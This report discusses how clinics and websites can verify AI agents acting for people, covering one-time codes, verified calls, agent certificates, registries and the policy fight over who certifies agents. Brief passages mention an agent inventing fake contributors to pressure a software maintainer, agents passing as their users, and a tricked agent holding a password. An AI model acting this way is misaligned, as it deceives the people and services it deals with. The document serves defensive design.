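This works with any telephone, but it fails if Ana is in a meeting or has changed her number, or if a thief has persuaded her mobile company to move her number to another SIM card. The clinic must not ring back the number the assistant called from unless that number is already in Ana's record, because the call would otherwise prove only that the caller can answer its own phone.

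Calls can also reach someone other than the person dialled, for example through forwarding. Peterson and Wendt's *Connected Identity for STIR*, a standard published in May 2026, lets the answering side return a signed token. The clinic could then learn which number had answered, but not whether Ana, her husband or another AI agent was speaking.

### A code from Ana's account

A one-time code could tell the clinic much more, and wouldn't depend on how the telephone network handles signatures. Suppose the clinic lets patients create permissions on its website. Before the assistant calls, Ana signs in and fills in a short form. The clinic stores the result and gives her a code:

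| Detail | What the clinic stores |
|---|---|
| Code | 481 906, valid for one change |
| Patient | Ana |
| Permitted change | Tuesday's appointment to Thursday or Friday afternoon, same branch |
| Deposit | At most 40 euros |
| Expiry | Friday 18:00 |

Ana gives the code to her assistant. The call then goes like this:

1. The assistant says that it is software calling for Ana, and asks for Thursday at three.
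2. The receptionist opens Ana's record and asks for the code.
3. The assistant reads it out, and she types it in.
4. The clinic's system shows her the limits that Ana approved, and marks the code as used once she books the slot.

The receptionist doesn't have to judge the voice or trust the number. If the assistant asked for the other branch or agreed to a 60-euro deposit, the system would refuse. Ana could also cancel the permission on the website, with immediate effect. If the clinic allowed three attempts, someone guessing a six-digit code would have a three-in-a-million chance of getting it right.

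Like a bearer token, the code can be stolen. A fraudster could call Ana, pretend to be the clinic and ask her to read it out. The limits reduce what he would gain, because he could only move one appointment to an afternoon she had already accepted.

The problem is more serious if the assistant has Ana's password for the clinic's site. It could then create the permission itself, and the code would prove only that the assistant could get into her account. The clinic would need to require a step the assistant can't complete, such as unlocking an app with Ana's fingerprint.

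A trial by the GSMA (the mobile operators' trade association) and three companies checks people who ring a call centre in roughly this way. An employee sends the question "Are you currently speaking with our customer support team?" to the customer's phone. The customer unlocks an app with a fingerprint or face scan and taps "Yes". Biometric Update (2026) reports that the check took only seconds in the partners' demonstration.

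The trial's question wouldn't suit Ana, because her assistant is doing the talking, so her honest answer would be "no". The clinic would have to ask whether she wanted this change. Her answer would be good evidence of what she wants, but she would have to be available during the call, which is part of what she hoped to avoid.

Both versions also require the clinic to have an online account system. A clinic that can build these checks can probably let agents change appointments online, with a token that names both Ana and her assistant. Agents are most likely to call small businesses that have no such system, and those businesses will mostly have to call back or take the caller's word.

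### Attempts to carry authority in the call itself

No finished standard or commercial product appears to carry an agent's delegation from its principal inside a telephone call. The closest proposal is *Verifiable Voice Protocol*, a draft by Daniel Hardman (2026) of the company Provenant. It separates the "accountable party", which has the right to use the number, from the "originating party", which signs the call. When a business hires a call centre, the business is the accountable party and the call centre is the originating party.

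The accountable party prepares a "dossier" of signed credentials in advance. The dossier can show who that party is, that it has a right to the number, and that it has permitted the originating party to sign calls. Each call carries a short-lived token with a link to the dossier. The receiving side verifies the token, follows the link, and checks the credentials, including whether any have been revoked.

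If Ana's assistant used her number, she could be the accountable party and the operator the originating party. The call would then carry evidence that she had authorized the operator, which an ordinary signed call can't provide. The draft's sample token is for a similar errand, a French call to arrange the next appointment, and includes the machine-readable goal "negotiate.schedule". If a token includes a goal, the dossier must prove that the accountable party authorized calls for that purpose. The permission can also limit calls to certain hours or places.

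Hardman discourages giving the call reason as free text, as Rich Call Data also does, because nobody can verify it. A goal code is easier to check but much less precise. The code "negotiate.schedule", for example, doesn't distinguish Thursday from Monday, or a deposit of 40 euros from one of 400. The clinic would still need something like a mandate for those details.

The protocol would also be hard for an individual to use. Ana would need credentials for herself and her number, from issuers that the clinic trusted, and somewhere to publish her dossier. According to Hardman, a first check of an unfamiliar dossier may take several seconds, while the token should last only about 15 seconds. Storing the results makes later checks faster, but this helps a call centre making thousands of calls more than a patient making one.

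The draft mentions AI only as something that might answer calls for a business, not as a caller. One author wrote it, the IETF had not adopted it, and the March version was due to expire on 20 September 2026.

The GSMA, which is working towards similar aims, demonstrated verified calls across networks in March 2026 and has since set up a working group, which is still writing the specifications (Johnson, 2026, in *Restoring Trust in Global Voice*). The GSMA wants calls to carry proof of the caller's identity, right to use a brand and intent. These plans are mainly for businesses that call customers, whereas Ana's assistant calls a business for a customer.

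Wendt and Śliwa's *VESPER* (2026), a July draft, could at least connect the assistant's calls to its web requests. It lets the receiving side verify that the organisation with a telephone number also controls a particular web domain. If the assistant signed its web requests as assistant.example and called from a number tied to that domain, the clinic could tell that both came from the same operator.

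Chris Wendt, who worked on that draft and on Rich Call Data, told a United Nations telecommunications workshop in March that a credential does not give an agent the right to act (Wendt (2026), in *Lessons Learned from Certificate Governance for Telephone Numbers*). Tying a telephone number to a domain does not give an agent that right either.

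## The dispute over who should certify agents, 2025–2026

Whether Ana's assistant signs a web request, presents a token or makes a call, the clinic relies on someone else to vouch for it. For websites, browser makers keep lists of trusted CAs. Nobody keeps a generally accepted list for agents, though many organisations would like to. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found that the internet's two main standards bodies duplicate each other's work on AI less than one might expect. The rivalry over who should vouch for agents is more direct, and involves the operators themselves, new CAs, registries, issuers of decentralised credentials, and companies that already carry web traffic or card payments.

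### Operators that vouch for themselves

Under Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes its keys on its own domain and needs nobody's approval, so a student's first agent can sign requests on the same terms as Muse. The drawback is that nobody checks anything about the operator except that it controls the domain.

According to IETF minutes (2025), engineer Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address. A disreputable operator might do this to claim another company's well-behaved traffic as its own. The current draft prevents this by making the signature cover the key directory's address.

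A directory also has no public history. If someone took over the operator's domain for an afternoon and put in a different key, the clinic could not find this out a month later unless someone had kept a copy of the directory from that afternoon.

Some operators also vouch for their customers. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents, says Web Bot Auth will let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents in a cryptographically secure way. The cryptography proves only that Browserbase made the assertion. Because those customers pay it, Browserbase has the same conflict of interest as a telephone provider that grades its own customers' calls.

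Cloudflare's *Building a better internet with responsible AI bot principles* asks companies to publish more about their AI bots, including the responsible legal entity, a contact for complaints and the purpose of each bot. This information would help the clinic find someone to complain to, but only if the operator told the truth.

### A certificate authority for agents

In April 2026 an engineer at CyberSecAI proposed giving agents their own certificates. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)*, cites a survey in which 16% of enterprises were already issuing certificates to AI agents, but argues that ordinary certificates last too long and don't limit what an agent may do.

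In APKI, an offline root CA certifies a CA at each organisation that runs agents. The organisation's CA then issues certificates to its own agents automatically, each normally valid for one hour. A certificate can include the agent's permitted tools, its spending limits, the AI model it uses and a trust score from 0 to 100. The initial score has five parts:

| What the CA assesses | Maximum points |
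|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence about the agent | 30 |
| The organisation's reputation | 20 |
| The agent's past behaviour | 20 |
| Evidence of which model it uses | 15 |
| Evidence of which code it runs | 15 |

A new agent has no past behaviour, so it can start with at most 80 points, just enough for the top tier, which covers financial operations. Even an agent from a company with no reputation could start at 60, enough for the tier that covers sensitive and regulated work. Such agents do receive less trust than established ones, as Sharif wants, but the difference may be smaller than a clinic would like.

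The score then falls unless services report good behaviour:

score now = max(0, last score − points lost per hour × hours since the last update)

Sharif gives two points an hour as a typical rate. Suppose Ana's assistant finishes a job at 18:00 on Friday with a score of 80, and she next needs it at 10:00 on Monday. Sixty-four idle hours would take off up to 128 points, so its score would be zero and every service would have to refuse it. The formula suits a company's agent that works around the clock, but a CA would need to choose a much slower rate for personal assistants.

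The operator's own CA would calculate these scores from reports by services such as the clinic. Sharif proposes safeguards, such as separating the people who calculate scores from those who issue certificates, and preventing any one service from moving a score by more than 15 points. A clinic could also subtract points from the scores of an operator it considered lenient. But Sharif leaves the rules for reporting behaviour, which the scores depend on, to a later document.

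APKI uses public logs like those for web certificates. A CA must enter each certificate in at least one independently run log, and services must reject certificates without proof of logging. The logs could become very large, because certificates last an hour and agents should renew them after 30 minutes. If ten million assistants ran all day, each would need 48 certificates, adding 480 million log entries a day.

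Public logs also create a privacy problem that website certificates mostly avoid. An APKI certificate has an optional field for the human principal. If the operator wrote Ana's name there and listed the clinic's booking system among the permitted tools, anyone could learn from the log that she was a patient. Sharif warns that agents' capabilities and scores will be visible to everyone, but doesn't discuss this field.

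Under Sharif's proposal, CAs would update their lists of revoked certificates every 60 seconds, and the root would have to be able to revoke an organisation's CA within 60 seconds. But Sharif also wants the root key kept on a machine disconnected from every network, and it is hard to see how staff could use it that quickly.

The larger difficulty is deciding which organisations to trust. Under APKI, the clinic is to guard against lookalike domains by accepting agents only from organisations whose identity it has confirmed and whose CA certificates it has obtained through a channel arranged in advance. Two banks could arrange this between themselves, but a small clinic would not negotiate with every company that sells an assistant. It would probably adopt someone else's list of trusted organisations, and whoever kept that list would in effect be the certifier. APKI does not specify who that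 should be. The draft was due to expire on 10 October 2026.

### Registries and naming services

Another group of proposals borrows from domain names. The IETF draft *Agent Identity Registry* (April 2026) proposes a Governance Authority to set policy, registry operators to maintain databases of agents, and registrars to check applicants and issue login tokens.

The draft is meant to make false identities expensive. Where possible, it ties each identity to a security chip whose key nobody can copy, so N identities require N devices, according to a later version published by the IETF. If a suitable device cost 20 euros, a thousand fake agents would cost 20,000 euros, but five would cost only 100. The method would therefore deter mass registration more than it would deter an agent that invents a few contributors to pressure a software maintainer.

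However, the later version also accepts virtual chips, which cloud companies create in software. If these chips are cheap, false identities will be cheap too. But if registrars refused virtual chips, millions of legitimate assistants in data centres would have to use the draft's lower tier, meant for agents without a chip.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) relies on domains instead. Cloudflare and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, support it, according to Claw Times. In its second version, a registration authority checks that the applicant controls a domain and records each registration in an append-only log. The IETF's *Agent Trust Negotiation* (2026) objects that ANS and similar services establish where an agent is and who it is, but not what should follow from that. It proposes adding a layer that records an agent's capabilities separately from the authority delegated to it.

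For Web Bot Auth, Cloudflare also has a simpler registry format, essentially a public list of addresses where sites can find operators' keys. Developers can add a "Signature Agent Card" that describes an agent's identity and purpose. Anyone can publish a registry, so an association of clinics could keep one for its members. The association would have to decide for itself what to check before adding an operator.

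The *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is discussing another registry, and its topics include revocation. W3C develops many of the web's standards, but its community groups cannot issue binding ones.

### Decentralised credentials

The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) wants to avoid a central registry. In March 2026 the identity-checking company Vouched gave DIF a framework now called the Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS). DIF's executive director, Grace Rachmany, argues that centralised identity systems "break down" when agents work across organisations (Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026)).

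KYA-OS combines verifiable credentials with decentralized identifiers, which let their holders publish keys without a central registry's permission. Ana could sign a credential authorizing her assistant, and the clinic could verify it without a prior arrangement with the operator.

The clinic would still have to decide whose credentials to believe. A valid signature would not help much if an unknown company had signed the credential stating that this Ana was the clinic's patient Ana. KYA-OS lets each clinic choose which issuers to trust, which avoids a single gatekeeper but leaves a small clinic with the same problem as APKI does.

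DIF has defined three levels of support for KYA-OS. Level 1 uses existing login systems, so companies can adopt it immediately. Level 2 adds revocation, and Level 3 adds unalterable audit records. A clinic told that an assistant "supports KYA-OS" would need to ask which level before assuming that the clinic could learn of a revocation. DIF reports early demonstrations in which agents bought things for consumers, but gives no usage figures.

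### Companies that already handle the traffic or the money

Cloudflare is already a certifier of sorts, because it decides which operators its customers see as "signed agents". Cloudflare says the first four were ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

According to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an operator who wants to be on Cloudflare's list must apply, satisfy the company's policy and have enough traffic. Cloudflare removes an entry if its traffic stops and restores it when the traffic returns. The article calls this quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping on the wider web. A traffic requirement is reasonable for a company that needs data before it judges a bot, but someone who runs a single assistant on a personal domain may never meet it, and APKI's falling scores penalise the same people.

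Visa and Mastercard are a second possible authority, because their programmes are meant to help shops tell approved agents from malicious bots (Lohe and Allen, *Securing agentic commerce*). Like Cloudflare, its rival Akamai works with Visa to check agents for shops (Akamai, 2026).

Card networks already decide which banks may issue their cards and can penalise merchants that break their rules. They could eventually require agents to be approved too. For now, an unapproved agent can usually type Ana's card number into an ordinary checkout page, and the network may not notice that an agent made the purchase.

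The operators of popular agents may prefer to write their own rules. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, are leading a "Personal Agent Protocol", according to クラウド Watch's *乱立するエージェント標準の本命になれるか MetaとSierraが主導する「Personal Agent Protocol」* (2026). Meta could spread the protocol quickly because so many people use its agent, Muse, but it would then be helping to write the rules by which others judge that agent.

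### Who could expel a bad agent?

The table compares these proposals with web certificates and American call signing:

| System | Who admits | What they check | Who can expel, and how fast | Can outsiders inspect the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | Browser makers admit CAs, which certify sites | The CA's compliance, and the site's control of its domain | Browser makers, the same day in an emergency | Yes, in certificate logs |
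| Signed calls in the US | The Governance Authority, through its Policy Administrator | Registration, company number and robocall certification | The Governance Authority, rarely; the FCC, with two days' notice to other providers in November 2026 | The FCC's list of providers, but no compulsory certificate log |
| Operator's own domain | Nobody | Control of the domain | Nobody, but each site can block it at once | Current keys only |
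| APKI | A root admits organisations, which certify their own agents | Evidence about the agent, its model and its operator | The issuing CA or the root, in about a minute if services check | Yes, in agent logs |
| Agent registries | Registrars or a registration authority | A domain or a security chip | The registry, at a speed that depends on how often services check | Yes for ANS |
| KYA-OS | Any issuer the service accepts | Whatever the issuer chooses | The issuer, from Level 2 upwards | Not necessarily |
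| Cloudflare's signed agents | Cloudflare | An application, its policy and traffic volume | Cloudflare, as quickly as it likes | The list, but not the reasoning |
| Visa and Mastercard | The card network | The network's own rules | The card network | No public log known |

APKI and ANS have the best public records. APKI also has the clearest automatic expiry, because an agent's certificate stops working within a day. Web Bot Auth signatures expire, but an operator's key can stay in its directory indefinitely. Payment tokens also expire, but the card network's approval of the agent doesn't have to.

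Neither APKI nor ANS has an enforcer like the browser makers. If the clinic ignored the logs and accepted expired certificates, nothing would happen to it. Cloudflare and the card networks have more power, since many shops depend on them, but they have not committed to recording their decisions in an independent public log. None of the agent systems in the table has all three features, which web certificates acquired only gradually.

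Even a strong enforcer would have less power over agents than browser makers have over websites. When Chrome rejects a site's certificate, the site can't avoid a warning by going without a certificate. But an operator that loses its approval can stop signing and send its agents as ordinary visitors. Losing approval therefore does an operator little harm unless approved agents get something valuable that undeclared agents don't.

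### The case against compulsory identification

Critics of Web Bot Auth fear that sites will create that incentive by shutting out everyone without approval. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that if sites can identify every bot with certainty, they can admit only those on a preapproved list and charge for a place on it. Large companies could pay, but many researchers, archivists and startups could not. A site could also exclude its competitors or critics.

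The EFF accepts that aggressive bots can take sites offline and that publishers have reason to fear losing readers to AI summaries. It considers the working group's aim of protecting sites from overload worthwhile. But it objects to giving site owners a veto over uses such as comparison shopping, accessibility tools and investigations of discrimination.

The EFF was also one of the organisations behind Let's Encrypt. That is consistent with its position on Web Bot Auth, because a web certificate identifies a site to its visitors, whereas Web Bot Auth identifies visitors, who may have good reasons to remain unknown.

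In slides available from the IETF, opponents showed the working group pairs of organisations that might block each other. One pair is Walmart and Amazon, because Walmart would like to see Amazon's prices and Amazon would presumably want to prevent that. Another is the social network X and a group that monitors hate speech.

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would go further than Web Bot Auth by making identification compulsory. More than 300 representatives of media companies lobbied for it in late September 2026. Bailey and Vartanian (2026), in *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots*, say the bill would force anyone who visits a site with automated software to disclose their identity and their reason for collecting public information. They point out that newspapers themselves depend on such software. For a prize-winning investigation in 2022, the Wall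 Street Journal analysed more than 31,000 financial disclosures from about 12,000 senior officials. A reporter who had to announce the purpose of each visit might alert the people under investigation.

The EFF opposes the bill too. In July, *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (Noble, 2026) defended collecting public data without disclosure. In November, *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots* (Daly and Noble, 2026) acknowledged that overly aggressive crawlers do harm but argued that the bill misses them.

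These arguments are strongest for software that reads public pages. They apply to Ana's assistant while it looks for a clinic with a free slot, but much less once it tries to move her appointment. A human would also have to identify herself to move an appointment, and the clinic would be negligent if it let an anonymous visitor do so. A law could set different rules for reading and acting, but a site that uses one list of approved agents for both applies the same rule to each.

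### The replies from Cloudflare and the working group

Web Bot Auth does not itself require anyone to sign. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers automated clients that "may want to" authenticate themselves. At the November 2025 meeting, Martin Thomson described the aim as letting bots build a reputation and get better service, but Kevin O'Connor expected the overall effect on the web to be negative. Several engineers, including Thomson, wanted the group to define the problem before discussing solutions, so the chairs dropped the detailed presentations.

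Rewarding some visitors with better service may eventually penalize the rest. But a site under heavy load has to turn some visitors away, and a signature is a better basis than an IP address for deciding which ones.

A third option would let bots prove something about themselves without giving a name. The IETF's July draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), says that identifying each bot helps a site monitor and block bad behaviour but could harm the open web. Private Access Control Tokens have a similar purpose. Their backers, who include Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the shopping platform Shopify, plan to submit the method for standardisation (Tarre (2026), in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). Browser makers could help enforce a system that works through their software, and most agent proposals lack that kind of help.

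Critics also worry about how much of this depends on Cloudflare, which helped write the Web Bot Auth draft and runs the list of signed agents. Minutes from the IETF (2025) show that a Cloudflare engineer, Mark Nottingham, introduced the problem at the July 2025 meeting that preceded the working group. Cloudflare also sells sites a way to charge automated visitors, so the EFF's prediction about payment is plausible.

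Cloudflare replies that anyone can implement the standards it uses, that site owners can choose other suppliers, and that it is "one option, not the whole stack". It also says it has no privileged access to the system. This is a good answer to the fear that Cloudflare will own the protocol, but a weaker one to concerns about the list, because a small site that uses Cloudflare will probably accept Cloudflare's judgement of which agents are trustworthy. An operator that Cloudflare leaves out could still sign its requests, but many sites might ignore the signature.

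In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets that let agents pay for access without having to identify themselves (Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). These could help a researcher who wants privacy and has a budget, but not an archive that can't afford to pay.

### The Trusted Agent Delegation coalition

Web Bot Auth began with a narrower task than certifying personal agents. The request for the working group, which cited Cloudflare software, excluded most uses by agents as "more uncertain and complex". The Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which Cloudflare announced in November 2026, is meant to address some of those uses. It aims to develop open standards that let an agent prove who it is and whom it works for, and to bring them to standards bodies including the IETF.

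Cloudflare is the coalition's only known member, and Rijo noted that the announcement named no others. Membership matters because the standards would work only if operators such as Meta and OpenAI sent the evidence and sites agreed to use it. In arguing for the coalition, Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents create, nearly all of which harm websites. This emphasis is unsurprising because Cloudflare's customers are websites, but operators and users may want different rules.

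The coalition may also compete with other bodies for the work. Le Hegaret wrote in October that W3C should become the place where AI companies and the rest of the web discuss agents (*W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, 2026). He wants agents to be able to act for people while humans stay at the centre of the web. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, focuses more on proving that a human authorized a transaction and set its limits, and he argues that this proof requires open standards (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026).

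### Limits that work without a certifier

Loosemore advises public services not to wait for this dispute to end. His August 2026 briefing recommends checking any evidence an agent provides, and limiting consequential actions whether or not it provides any.

The clinic might divide its website like this:

| Action | Evidence from an agent | The clinic's own limit |
|---|---|---|
| See free appointments | None needed | A cap on requests per minute |
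| Move an appointment | Checked if offered | One move a week, with a receipt and a day to undo it |
| Cancel an operation | Checked if offered | Ana confirms on her phone |

The EFF would probably object little to the first row, since a researcher could read the page without registering. The last row protects Ana even if a tricked agent has her password, as long as the agent can't also answer on her phone.

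One of Loosemore's diagrams gives the rule "No signature, no entry", which is stricter than his text. Applied literally, this rule would encourage operators to use agents that pass for their users, and Loosemore says a service may be unable to detect them. The rule makes more sense for a channel reserved for agents.

The approach inconveniences people who don't use agents. Because the clinic often can't tell whether a person or an agent is using its website, Ana's neighbour would face the same weekly limit and confirmation when she used it herself. If the clinic asked for too many confirmations, people would again approve them by reflex, so it would have to save them for actions that are hard to reverse.

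Loosemore admits he doesn't know whether methods developed for payments will work for health, housing or benefits. A refund can correct a mistaken purchase, but a patient who loses an operation slot may wait months for another. His checks also wouldn't deal with a large rise in legitimate requests. He reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company began using AI to file them. Every objection could have had a valid signature and permission from a real person, and the municipality would still have had five times as many to answer.
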